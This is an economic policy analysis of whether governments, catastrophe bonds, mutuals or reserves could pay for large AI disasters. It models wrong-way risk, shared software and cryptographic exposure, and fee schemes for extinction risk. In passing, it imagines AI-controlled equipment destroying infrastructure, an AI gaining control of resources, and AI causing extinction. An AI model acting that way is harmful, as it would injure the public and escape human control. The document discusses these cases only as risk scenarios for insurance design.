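Comparing a loss with last year's revenue assumes that the revenue survives the disaster. The following model drops that assumption. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let *L* be the loss and *C* the government's payout capacity before the disaster, meaning what it could hand to claimants within a year. Let *k* be the capacity that the disaster destroys for each dollar of loss. The payout *P* is whichever is smaller, the loss or the remaining capacity, and it can't fall below zero:

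$$P=\min\{L,\;\max(0,\;C-kL)\}$$

Suppose *C* is $3 trillion and *k* is 0.5. A $1 trillion loss destroys $0.5 trillion of capacity and leaves $2.5 trillion, so the government pays every claim. A $2 trillion loss leaves $2 trillion, which is just enough. A $4 trillion loss leaves only $1 trillion, or 25 cents for each dollar of claims. A $6 trillion loss leaves nothing. If *k* were zero, victims of the $4 trillion disaster would get $3 trillion.

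Once the loss passes $2 trillion, each further dollar of loss reduces the total available to claimants by 50 cents. The victims of a $4 trillion disaster would therefore receive less money in total than the victims of a $1.5 trillion one. Under an ordinary insurance policy limit, the total stays fixed however far the loss exceeds the limit.

| *k* | Largest loss paid in full | Loss at which payment reaches zero | Payment after a $3 trillion loss |
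|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 trillion | Never | $3 trillion |
| 0.5 | $2 trillion | $6 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 1 | $1.5 trillion | $3 trillion | $0 |
| 5 | $0.5 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $0 |

The $3 trillion figure for *C* has some basis in experience. In fiscal 2020, the first year of COVID-19, the federal deficit grew by about 10 percent of GDP, which would be about $3 trillion today. But the debt was about 80 percent of GDP then, and interest rates were close to zero. Both are higher now, so the true figure could be lower.

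The value of *k* is much harder to estimate. Lost taxes are the easiest part. At 17 cents of tax per dollar of output, a disaster that cost $3 of output for each dollar of direct damage would produce a *k* of 0.5 from taxes alone. If lost output were 30 times the direct damage, roughly as in Trout, Koyejo and colleagues' worst case, *k* would be about 5, and the government could pay in full only up to $500 billion. That ratio is unlikely to hold for bigger disasters, because $1 trillion of direct damage would then cost $30 trillion of output, a fifth of everything the country produces in five years.

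COVID-19, by contrast, had a direct health-related cost to the United States of roughly $10 trillion, yet federal revenue fell by only about 1 percent in fiscal 2020, and Congress passed some $5 trillion of relief in 2020 and 2021. Under the model with a *k* of 0.5, the government would have had nothing left. Such cost estimates consist largely of a money value placed on death and illness, and many of those who died had already retired, so their deaths reduced the tax base little. The relief also supported tax revenue by keeping incomes and share prices up. Some of the cost appeared later as inflation, which reached 9 percent in June 2022 and reduced what the relief could buy.

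So *k* depends on both what the disaster damages and how much. It would be higher if production stopped for months, the victims were mostly of working age, or lenders began to doubt that the government would repay them. It would be lower if other regions could take over the lost production and if tax offices, banks and bond dealers had backup systems that the same attack could not reach.

It probably isn't constant, either. A modest disaster may make borrowing cheaper, as happened in 2008, while a slightly worse one might close the bond market and remove most of the government's capacity at once. A straight line can't represent that sudden drop, so the model is more useful for comparing disasters than for finding the exact size at which the guarantee would fail.

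### Taxes and the price of AI shares

Very little federal revenue comes directly from AI companies' profits, so revenue would hardly fall if every AI developer went bankrupt and nothing else changed. Individual income and payroll taxes made up $2,831 billion of the $3,320 billion the government collected in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, or about 85 percent, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Employers withheld most of that from wages. A month later, the office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) found that total receipts were up 5 percent from the year before even though corporate income tax had fallen.

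An AI accident could also start a stock market crash if regulators responded by suspending the large models, as Japan shut its reactors after Fukushima. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, notes that seven technology companies make up 35 percent of the US stock market and that AI-related investment accounted for over 90 percent of economic growth in the first half of 2025. A fall on the scale of the dot-com crash of 2000 could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. Ramzanali is writing about a crash caused by over-investment rather than by an accident.

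Borrowing has made such a crash more dangerous. Debt issued for advanced computing had reached $680 billion by October 2026, five times the total for 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's November stability report, as covered by the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a speech that AI companies had more than $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet obligations and warned that these could magnify losses (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). According to the same report, however, the biggest companies back many of these deals and might absorb the losses before they reached the rest of the financial system. But those companies may also have more to lose than their balance sheets show.

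Federal receipts fell by 18 percent between fiscal 2007 and 2009, during the last financial crisis, and the same fall now would cost the government about $940 billion a year. If an AI disaster with $200 billion of direct damage caused such a fall, *k* would be 4.7 in a single year. That is severe wrong-way risk, but in the model the government would still have about $2 trillion, ten times what it owed. A high *k* does the most harm when the loss is already large.

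This assumes the government could still borrow as easily as it did in 2008. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey of market professionals, 48 percent cited higher long-term interest rates as a risk and 43 percent cited the sustainability of government debt, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. Treasury yields had risen significantly since the spring report, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet. With a debt of about $30 trillion, each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost about $300 billion a year. Investors may still buy Treasury bonds in the next panic, but there is less reason to count on that than there was in 2008.

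### Banks and government offices that use the same software

In late August 2026, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. He called frontier AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate threat to the global financial system, according to Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026). Frontier models could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks on a system that already relies on a few cloud and technology providers.

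American market professionals have also become more worried about AI. The share who named it as a notable risk to financial stability rose from 30 percent in the Federal Reserve's autumn 2025 survey to 50 percent in spring 2026, and then to 87 percent in the report of 13 November, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The surveys were small, with 23 respondents in autumn 2025 and about 20 in spring 2026, and the answers mix fears of hacking with fears of an investment bust. Yicai reports that respondents thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the gravest consequences of the risks they named. A guarantor would face both at once if a cyberattack led to claims that it could not borrow to pay because lenders doubted its debt was sustainable.

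Shared software can expose financial institutions and public authorities to the same attack. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (November 2025) warns that an attack on one critical outside provider could affect many institutions, especially if they had no substitute for its services. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) extends the warning to public authorities, which also depend on a few providers.

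Suppose a bank's systems and the government office that would pay its customers' claims each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. If they fail independently, both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If both depend on the same cloud provider and fail exactly when it does, they fail together once in 100 years. Each is still as reliable on its own, but the chance that the office can't pay when the bank has failed has risen from 1 percent to 100 percent.

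The office might also shut down its own systems. DiMolfetta's *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (2026) reports that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network did so in November 2026 and gave affected financial institutions more time to file reports. The bureau collects reports of suspicious transactions and doesn't pay claims, so a delay was tolerable. An office paying for people's food and rent after a disaster would face a harder choice between stopping payments and sending them through systems that attackers might control. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reports that, after a breach at the Treasury, the main federal bank regulators assured Congress that they were vigilant. Vigilance lowers the chance of an attack but doesn't provide a backup if a bank's or an office's system fails.

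In his speech on 16 November, Barr added that AI agents acting for bank customers could speed up bank runs. They might notice a sign of trouble and move deposits before bankers or regulators could respond, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) describes. The government already guarantees bank deposits, and when customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day in March 2023, the authorities decided to protect even deposits above the legal limit. A run that followed an AI attack would bring a second set of claims on the same public finances that back an AI guarantee, reducing *C* before any victims of the attack had applied for compensation.

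Barr also worried that traders using a handful of similar models could all react the same way to a shared flaw or manipulated data. He acknowledged that few firms yet let generative AI trade on its own, so this danger is mostly in the future, while the dependence on a few cloud providers already exists.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Two cloud providers with separate staff and data centers may still rely on the same mathematics to protect their customers' data. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there.

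Banks use cryptography to keep instructions secret and to check who sent them. When a bank receives an order to pay someone $10,000, it checks a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. If an attacker could produce one too, the bank could no longer tell a real government payment from a forged one. It would probably stop automatic payments until it could confirm them some other way. The government might then have no safe way to send payouts, even if it had trillions of dollars to pay them.

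Nothing in the joint statement suggests that this is about to happen. The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods approved by the US standards agency NIST to withstand attacks by quantum computers. They have told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They don't name the affected algorithms, so an outsider can't tell whether any payment system depends on them or whether the flaws would make an attack practical. Two days earlier, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The statement has since established that there are real weaknesses, but a mathematical weakness can be far from a usable attack.

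Replacing the old methods would remove most of the risk, because the new standards use different mathematics. Both companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, starting with the critical ones. The Bank of England told lenders on 2 December to switch as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026).

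A payment needs safe systems at both ends, however. If the Treasury switched in 2027 and a claimant's small local bank took until 2030, payments through that bank could remain vulnerable for three years. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research, so others may find the same weaknesses before the slowest banks have finished switching. A government would take on more wrong-way risk by selling an AI guarantee during those years than by selling the same guarantee afterwards.

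### Could AI growth make the guarantor stronger?

An AI disaster that caused trillions of dollars in damage would probably happen in a world where people use powerful AI for almost everything. That world might be much richer than today's, in which case the guarantor's finances would be stronger than estimates based on present revenue suggest. This is right-way risk, because the technology that created the danger would also have increased the guarantor's ability to pay for the damage. It is a serious argument for a state guarantee. The European Central Bank expects AI to raise long-term growth, though it also warns about the risks.

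If AI made the US economy 20 percent larger than it would otherwise be, the government would collect about $1 trillion more each year at present tax rates. If its payout capacity grew in proportion, *C* would rise from $3 trillion to $3.6 trillion. With *k* still at 0.5, the government could pay up to $2.4 trillion in full, up from $2 trillion.

But an economy that had grown by relying on AI would lose more when it had to stop using AI. If that dependence raised *k* from 0.5 to 0.8, the largest loss the government could pay in full would be $3.6 trillion divided by 1.8, or $2 trillion, the same as before the growth. The loss might well grow too, because there would be more for a disaster to damage. If *C* and *L* both doubled and *k* stayed the same, claimants would get the same share of their losses as before.

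Growth might also bring in less tax than expected. In one of three scenarios for AI and the economy that Barr described in February 2026, a large part of the population becomes unemployable (Gioino, 2026, *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*). Income would then move from wages, the source of most federal revenue, to the owners of AI companies. Congress could raise taxes on profits and capital, but it would have to do so before the disaster for the money to help. The present boom has not yet raised corporate tax receipts, probably in part because a 2025 law lets companies deduct much of their investment immediately.

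The right-way risk argument is much more convincing for ordinary accidents. If a faulty model caused $50 billion of damage and its developer repaired it within a week, everyone else could go on using AI and paying tax on what they earned with it, so the government would be better able to pay than it is today. The argument fails mainly for disasters that force people to stop using the AI that made them richer.

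### Victims in other countries

American companies sell their models worldwide, so an American model could do most of its damage abroad. If it crippled banks in India or Brazil, the United States might lose almost nothing at home and could pay foreign victims, much as donors helped Dominica. A loss of $200 billion would be a national disaster in either country but would equal only two weeks of US federal revenue.

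A small change to the model allows for this. Let *h* be the share of the loss that falls in the guarantor's own country, and suppose that damage abroad doesn't reduce the guarantor's capacity to pay. The remaining capacity is then *C* − *hkL*. With *C* at $3 trillion, *k* at 0.5 and 20 percent of the damage at home, the government could pay in full for losses up to about $2.7 trillion. If all the damage were at home, that limit would fall to $2 trillion.

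The US government might not pay even if it could. American voters might support aid to foreign victims but resist a legal duty to pay them hundreds of billions of dollars in compensation. Congress would have to write foreigners' right to claim into the statute before a disaster. Otherwise, the government would owe nothing when the victims were foreign, which is when it would be most able to pay.

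A disaster abroad can also harm the US economy. Foreign governments might ban American models afterward, which would cut the companies' sales and share prices, and American banks might find the same flaw in their own software. In those cases *k* would also apply to some of the foreign loss. Payments abroad would use up real resources too. To pay $1 trillion in compensation to rebuild hospitals in another country, the United States would have to send goods, sell assets or borrow from foreigners.

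Countries that use AI without hosting its developers are in a worse position to guarantee losses. If Portugal guaranteed losses from American models used by Portuguese companies, the damage would reduce its own tax base, while much of the profit from AI growth, and the tax on that profit, would go to the United States. Portugal would therefore have little of the right-way risk that might help the United States. It would benefit more from a share of the developers' premiums or a claim on their home government than from a larger promise from its own treasury.

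### Workers and factories that survive

After a cyberattack that only emptied bank accounts and erased records, the country could still produce as much as before. If the central bank created money to restore the lost balances, people would have no more money than before the attack and just as many goods to buy, so prices need not rise much. This is the strongest objection to worrying about wrong-way risk.

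The loss from an attack on software depends on how quickly the software returns. The United States produces about $80 billion of output a day. If an attack stopped half of that for 30 days, the country would lose $1.2 trillion of output and the Treasury would lose about $210 billion of tax. That is far more than a short cloud failure would cost, but the tax loss gives a *k* of only 0.17. A government with $3 trillion of capacity could still pay in full for losses up to about $2.6 trillion, provided it could borrow and send the money.

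COVID-19 also supports the optimists. US output fell by about 8 percent in one quarter of 2020, though nearly all the country's factories and offices were undamaged. Congress approved payments to households in late March, and tens of millions of people had the money in their bank accounts by mid-April. The tax authority had their names and bank details, and its computers and the banks' computers were working.

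In an AI-enabled cyberattack, unlike in a pandemic, the computer systems that made those payments possible could be the first to fail. A country could then be unable to pay even if it kept its workers, its factories and most of its wealth.

### Losses that are large and losses that disable

The capacity model leaves this out, because it treats any capacity that remains as money the government can deliver. Let *a* be the share of the remaining capacity that the government can actually get to claimants in a given period. The payout becomes

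$$P=\min\{L,\;a\,(C-kL)\}$$

as long as *C* − *kL* is positive. Compare two invented disasters over the first three months, with *C* at $3 trillion and *k* at 0.5. In the first, AI-controlled equipment wrecks dams, power lines and factories along the West Coast and causes $1 trillion of damage. The government has $2.5 trillion of capacity left and, with its systems in the rest of the country still running, could deliver half of it if necessary. That is $1.25 trillion, more than enough. Builders and materials might be short, as they were in wartime Britain, but the government could pay every valid claim.

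The second disaster is an attack on payment systems that causes only $50 billion of damage, a twentieth as much as the first. Almost all the government's capacity to pay survives, but it can deliver just 1 percent of that capacity, or about $30 billion, in those three months, so claimants get 60 cents on the dollar.

Even that is probably too generous, because AI victims wouldn't be the only people waiting. The federal government spends about $140 billion a week, including on pensions and soldiers' pay, so a one-week stoppage would delay nearly three times what the attack cost. The Treasury could ask banks to repeat last month's pension and benefit payments from backup files, but this wouldn't help new claimants, who weren't on last month's list.

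A dollar limit would not account for this difference. A guarantee capped at $500 billion would exclude half of the West Coast loss, which the government could afford to pay, and cover all the losses from the payment attack, which it could not pay on time. Paper checks used to offer a slow alternative when electronic payments failed, but the federal government stopped issuing most of them at the end of September 2025.

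## AI catastrophe bonds and money set aside before the disaster

A government that raises money after a disaster depends on whatever taxes, lenders and payment systems are left. *Prefunding*, or setting the money aside beforehand, protects claimants if tax revenue falls or the government can't sell bonds, as long as the reserve keeps its value and someone can still pay it out.

### How a catastrophe bond works

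Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, and the industry began selling some of its largest risks to investors. Sen (2024), in *Prospect Theory and the Appeal of Catastrophe Bonds*, describes how a *catastrophe bond* might provide $100 million of cover against a Florida hurricane for three years:

1. The *sponsor*, usually an insurer, sets up a separate company whose only business is the bond.
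2. Investors buy the bond for $100 million. The company puts their money in a trust that holds safe assets, such as US Treasury bonds.
3. The sponsor pays a yearly premium, which goes to the investors along with the interest on those assets.
4. If the hurricane strikes, the trust's money pays the sponsor's claims and the investors lose it. If three years pass without one, they get it back.

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money in advance, so the sponsor doesn't have to trust them to pay later. In *The Risk Implications of Insurance Securitization*, Hagendorff, Hagendorff and colleagues (2014) studied 69 bond issues and found that sponsors became less likely to default than insurers without bonds. But insurers with safer portfolios found it easiest to issue bonds, and almost all sponsors that had little exposure to catastrophes took on more within two years. An AI developer that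 sponsors a bond might likewise worry less about releasing a risky model.

The contract also has to define what triggers payment. The trigger can be the sponsor's own losses, losses across the industry, a physical measurement such as an earthquake's strength, or a model's estimate, as in the Caribbean risk pool.

Investors have taken on little risk that resembles an AI disaster. The first catastrophe bond to cover US terrorism gave the insurer AXA XL $67.5 million of protection (Evans 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*). No sponsor had publicly marketed a new cyber bond in 2026 by early September (Evans 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). The investment manager Man Group expects existing cyber bonds to withstand the turbulence caused by Anthropic's Mythos model (Willard 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). That is good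 for investors, but it suggests that the bonds would pay out little after attacks of that kind.

### Bonds sponsored by AI developers

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves. In AI Frontiers, they add that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a license. An independent index would rate each developer's safety practices. Developers with worse ratings would pay investors more, making the payment a *risk-priced premium*, which rises with the expected harm of the insured activity.

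Reti and Weil assume that the average yearly loss would be 2 percent of the money in the trust. Investors would want that 2 percent plus four to six times as much again, because the risk is new and hard to estimate, so the developers would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million, the $50 million would support a trust of about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

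On these assumptions, the trust would pay out an average of only $7 million to $10 million a year. Developers that saved the $50 million instead would need seven to ten years to build the same fund, though they would keep it if nothing went wrong. The bond would make the full amount available from the first day.

Choosing what triggers payment is harder than setting the price. A court ruling would be accurate but slow. A measured event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow fast payment but might miss a real catastrophe. Paying once AI losses across the whole industry pass some total would avoid arguments over blame but give each developer less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it. Victims could still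 wait years, as Merck did after NotPetya.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted trigger for payment. An outage at a model provider or the withdrawal of a faulty model can be easy to observe but a poor measure of insured companies' losses. Carpenter and colleagues argue in AI Frontiers that bond investors would face the same shortage of loss data as insurers. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone would still have to do an expensive risk assessment. They note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

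Reti and Weil reply that weak demand would be informative, since it might mean the risk is higher than developers and regulators had assumed. It might also mean investors did not know how to judge the risk.

They also acknowledge that an AI disaster would probably push down AI share prices just as the bondholders lost their money, whereas hurricanes have little effect on share prices. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but whoever took the other side of that bet would bear the loss.

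An AI catastrophe bond could still pay after a disaster because the money would already be in the trust. Investors would charge for the risk in advance through a higher premium. After a payout, developers would need to refill the trust, but frightened investors might refuse to buy another bond, leaving the trust empty if a second AI disaster happened.

The contract would also have to pay victims directly. If the money went to a bankrupt developer, its other creditors might claim a share.

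### Would the members of an AI mutual survive?

A *mutual* is an insurer owned by its customers. In 1752, Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in Philadelphia that encouraged its members to build in brick (Transformer, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*). *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier AI developers that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. All three authors work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they have a commercial interest in AI insurance.

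The proposed model for an AI mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by American nuclear operators. An operator can buy a policy only if it belongs to the industry's safety institute, whose inspections help set the operator's premium. But the insurer mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of replacing lost power. An AI mutual would have to cover harm to the public, which could be far larger than its members' own losses.

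The mutual could collect money in advance, or it could ask members to contribute after a disaster. In an invented example, five members have together paid $5 billion into a fund and each has promised another $4 billion if needed, for a total of $25 billion. One member's model causes a disaster and the member goes bankrupt, which leaves $21 billion. Regulators then suspend similar models, and two more members whose only business is those models also fail, which leaves $13 billion. The mutual has lost $12 billion in promised contributions but none of the $5 billion it collected in advance, provided it didn't invest that money in AI shares.

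Customers might instead blame one careless developer and would then probably move to its competitors, which could easily pay their contributions (right-way risk). But all members would suffer if the disaster exposed a flaw in every model, or if the public stopped distinguishing between developers. In that case, large companies such as Alphabet, which still earns most of its revenue from advertising, would be most likely to pay.

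Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing gives some idea of the claims a member might face. In it, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity and discloses uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. After a disaster, those parties might claim against the company at the same time as the mutual asked it for money. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is less than a tenth of even a $20 billion loss.

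A rival proposal in Lawfare would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests this might lead them to set up a mutual insurer voluntarily. Joint liability gives developers a reason to watch one another, but it provides no money that would still be available if they all failed.

### Why full collateral is expensive

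An ordinary insurer can promise far more than it holds because its customers rarely all claim at once. Suppose ten customers each want $100 million of cover against a different disaster, and each disaster has an independent 1 percent chance of happening in a year. Covering them all with catastrophe bonds would tie up $1 billion. An insurer with $200 million could pay every claim unless three or more disasters happened in the same year, which would occur about once in 9,000 years.

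In *Catastrophe Bonds, Reinsurance, and the Optimal Collateralization of Risk-Transfer*, Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2006) ask why anyone would give up this saving. In their example, an insurer has $150 and two customers. Customer A has a 10 percent chance of losing $100, and customer B has a 1 percent chance. The insurer can pay either loss in full, but if both happen, each customer gets $75.

B has a loss in 1 percent of the cases where A has one, and A has a loss in 10 percent of the cases where B has one. B's conditional default probability is therefore ten times A's, although they hold identical policies from the same insurer. On average, A recovers 99.75 cents per dollar of loss and B 97.5 cents. Moving $50 from the insurer into a bond that pays only B raises B's recovery to 98.3 cents and lowers A's to about 99.7 cents.

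Collateral is worth most to customers whose losses tend to come when the insurer is already short of money. Victims of an AI disaster could easily be among them. Lakdawalla and Zanjani show that a bond can help only if the insurer might fail, if bankruptcy rules divide its remaining money mechanically, and if some customers are more exposed than others. Even then, the cost of tying up the money may outweigh the benefit.

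For AI, the saving that a bond gives up may be small. If one disaster hit all ten customers in the earlier example, the insurer would need the full $1 billion anyway. It could still save by combining AI risks with unrelated ones, such as earthquakes.

People seem willing to pay a lot for certainty. Sen describes an experiment in which students would pay $700 for fire insurance on a house, but only $500 if the insurer had a 1 percent chance of not paying. They wanted a 29 percent discount, while standard economic theory predicts about 1 percent.

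At Reti and Weil's prices, a developer would pay $10 million to $14 million a year for each $100 million of catastrophe bond cover, and the average payout would be $2 million a year. If the state had a 50 percent chance of defaulting after a catastrophe, its guarantee for the same amount would pay an average of $1 million a year. The bond would therefore add only $1 million a year in expected compensation. That is poor value for claims that can wait until the economy recovers, but it could be good value for food, medicine and wages in the first month.

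### The four bonds that Lehman Brothers impaired

Before 2008, many catastrophe bonds relied on a bank to protect their collateral. The trust holding the collateral invested it in securities and passed the returns to the bank. In exchange, the bank paid steady interest and promised to make up any fall in the securities' value. Under this arrangement, called a *total return swap*, investors could ignore what the trust had bought as long as the bank survived.

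Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch* lists four catastrophe bonds that had a Lehman subsidiary as swap provider: Willow Re ($250 million), Newton Re ($150 million), Ajax Re ($100 million) and Carillon ($84.5 million). Insurance Insider ILS puts their share of the market at about 4 percent.

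The rating agency A.M. Best thought another bank was unlikely to take Lehman's place, and the collateral's value was uncertain (Insurance Journal, *Best Lowers Debt Ratings on 3 Lehman-linked Cat Bonds*, 2008). Willow Re soon missed an interest payment (Artemis, *Ajax Re catastrophe bond likely to default on interest payment*). Artemis also reported that Carillon lacked the money to repay its investors in full when it came due. Newton Re was the last of the four to default, in January 2011 (Insurance Insider ILS, *Final Lehman-struck bond defaults*, 2011).

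No natural disaster caused these failures. If a hurricane had struck while the collateral was impaired, the insurers that sponsored the bonds could have received less than the cover they had paid for, but the two events would have coincided only by chance. An AI-enabled attack on the financial system, however, could trigger a bond and disable its collateral on the same day.

Issuers responded by changing how the bonds held their collateral and by telling investors more about it. Dhillon writes in *Cutting credit* that the aim was to separate insurance risk from credit risk. For many newer bonds, issuers dropped the bank swap and put investors' money into funds that hold US Treasury bills (short-term government debt). Other bonds hold notes from the World Bank or the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development as collateral.

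### When the reserve is government debt

Treasury bills would have been excellent collateral in 2008. They also lose little value when interest rates rise. If rates rose from 4 to 9 percent, a ten-year Treasury bond would lose about a third of its market value, but a three-month bill would lose only about 1 percent.

But if an AI disaster stopped the Treasury from selling new debt for long, the government might be unable to repay the Treasury bills in the trust. The same failure would stop both the state's own payments and the payouts from the bond meant to replace them. Inflation and broken payment systems would threaten the trust's payouts as much as the state's own.

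A federal disaster fund that held Treasury debt would give even less protection than a private trust. The Treasury would owe the money to itself, so to spend the fund it would have to tax or borrow, as it would without one. The government could prepare better by reducing its debt to the public, which would save interest and leave it more room to borrow, but it would still need a working bond market after the disaster.

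### Foreign assets and full warehouses

If the US were the only government to lose its credit, foreign bonds would keep most of their value. A country could sell them to pay for imports, as long as other countries still had goods to spare. Norway's fund, which invests only abroad, holds about $2 trillion, roughly four times the country's yearly output. Its largest holdings include Nvidia and Microsoft, so an AI crash would reduce its value too.

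A stockpile of goods doesn't depend on lenders or share prices. A sack of rice feeds the same number of people after prices double, so inflation doesn't reduce the real value of the payment. But goods spoil or go out of date, and the government has to guess which ones people will need.

| Reserve | After a crash in AI shares | After an attack on payment systems | After a loss of US government credit | During a severe pandemic |
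|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company shares | Lose much of their value | Probably fall, and are hard to sell | Probably fall | Uncertain |
| US Treasury bills | Probably hold their value | Safe, but perhaps impossible to spend | May go unpaid or lose buying power | Hold their value, but goods may be scarce |
| Foreign government bonds | Probably hold their value | Usable if foreign banks still work | Mostly hold their value | Buy little if exporters are sick too |
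| Food, medicine and spare equipment | Unaffected | Usable if trucks can deliver them | Unaffected | Very useful, if they are the right kind |

An engineered virus might require a vaccine that nobody has stockpiled, though masks and basic medicines would still help. Spare parts are especially useful after attacks on the power grid, because a large transformer can take two to four years to arrive from the factory. A utility that already owns a spare may restore power years earlier than one that has only the money to order it.

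Set against the losses a guarantee might have to cover, most of the financial reserves are small.

| Reserve | Approximate amount | Share of a $20 billion loss | Share of a $200 billion loss | Share of a $3 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI catastrophe bonds | up to $0.5 billion | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.02% |
| AI catastrophe bonds after some years of growth | up to $5 billion | 25% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
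| All catastrophe bonds at the end of 2025 | $60 billion | 100% | 30% | 2% |
| US foreign currency reserves | $40 billion | 100% | 20% | 1.3% |
| US government gold, at late 2025 prices | $1 trillion | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Existing catastrophe bonds cover hurricanes and other disasters, so the third row shows only the size of the market. The gold would also raise less than the figure given, because selling that much at once would drive down the price.

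Developers could not simply issue larger bonds. At Reti and Weil's rates, $1 trillion of cover would cost $100 billion to $140 billion a year, or 2 to 3 percent of federal revenue, and investors might not be willing to provide that much.

Physical stocks can achieve more per dollar because they only have to meet basic needs for a limited time. At $2 per person per day, three months of staple food for 340 million Americans would cost about $61 billion, plus storage. Local governments could hand out the food using paper lists. This would keep people fed while officials repaired the payment systems, though it would not replace anyone's house or savings.

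## Extinction-level risk and premiums for a payout that cannot be made

If an AI system killed everyone, no claimants and no government would remain, so any state guarantee would certainly default. Trout (2024) proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government charge AI developers for cover against disasters, including extinction. Paying in advance is meant to make developers take less risk, even if nobody could collect on the cover.

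### A fee for every training run

Trout's programme would be compulsory for any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of *effective compute*, meaning the number of calculations adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It would work like this:

1. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
2. Every year or so, the agency asks experts how likely each disaster is for a model of a given size. Most of the experts are independent, but developers must take part too if they want to train a frontier model before the next survey.
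3. The agency turns the answers into a scale of fees, and developers pay a fee for each training run.
4. The government spends the money on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research.

In return, the government would pay the damages a developer would otherwise owe. A companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), leaves smaller risks to private insurers and reserves government schemes for risks those insurers strictly cannot cover.

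The US government used a cruder formula for nuclear plants, multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number to set its indemnity fee, so an operator could lower the fee only by designing a smaller plant. Trout's programme could have the same flaw. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, and his sample survey question describes a model only by its compute. If nothing else counted, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for runs of equal size, so developers would have a reason to train smaller models but not safer ones. The paper also mentions individualized fees, which could avoid this.

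Trout recommends distributing the research money through *quadratic financing*, in which the government tops up private contributions. A project receives the square of the sum of the contributions' square roots. If one developer gives $100 million, the project gets $100 million. If four developers give $25 million each, it gets $400 million, of which the government supplies $300 million. Research that helps the whole industry therefore gets the most public money, provided nobody poses as several contributors.

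Charging for disaster cover normally helps a government offset the cost of the relief it would have to pay anyway. Trout concedes in his first footnote that this financial reason for charging doesn't apply to existential risks, because governments are judgment-proof against them too.

### Deterrence without a solvent payer

Without a payout, the premium is a tax on expected harm, which economists call a *Pigouvian tax*, and Trout accepts that description. If a training run has a probability *p* of causing extinction, and *V* is the value of everything that would be lost, the fee is *p* times *V*. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, as Filan (2024) notes in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. At that rate, the lives of the world's 8 billion people are valued at $80 quadrillion, and the developer of a run with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone would pay $800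 million.

Suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $100 million on extra testing. Its fee would fall by $400 million, so it would do the testing. It would have this incentive even if the government could not survive the disaster or pay anyone afterwards. The fee therefore still deters the developer from taking risks, even though wrong-way risk makes the guarantee worthless as compensation.

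The deterrent depends on getting the price right. If the survey put the risk ten times too low, the fee would be $80 million and the testing would save only $40 million, which is less than it cost, so the developer would skip the testing.

| What the valuation counts | Value | Fee at 1 in 1 billion | Fee at 1 in 100 million | Fee at 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years of world output | $2.3 quadrillion | $2.3 million | $23 million | $2.3 billion |
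| 340 million Americans | $3.4 quadrillion | $3.4 million | $34 million | $3.4 billion |
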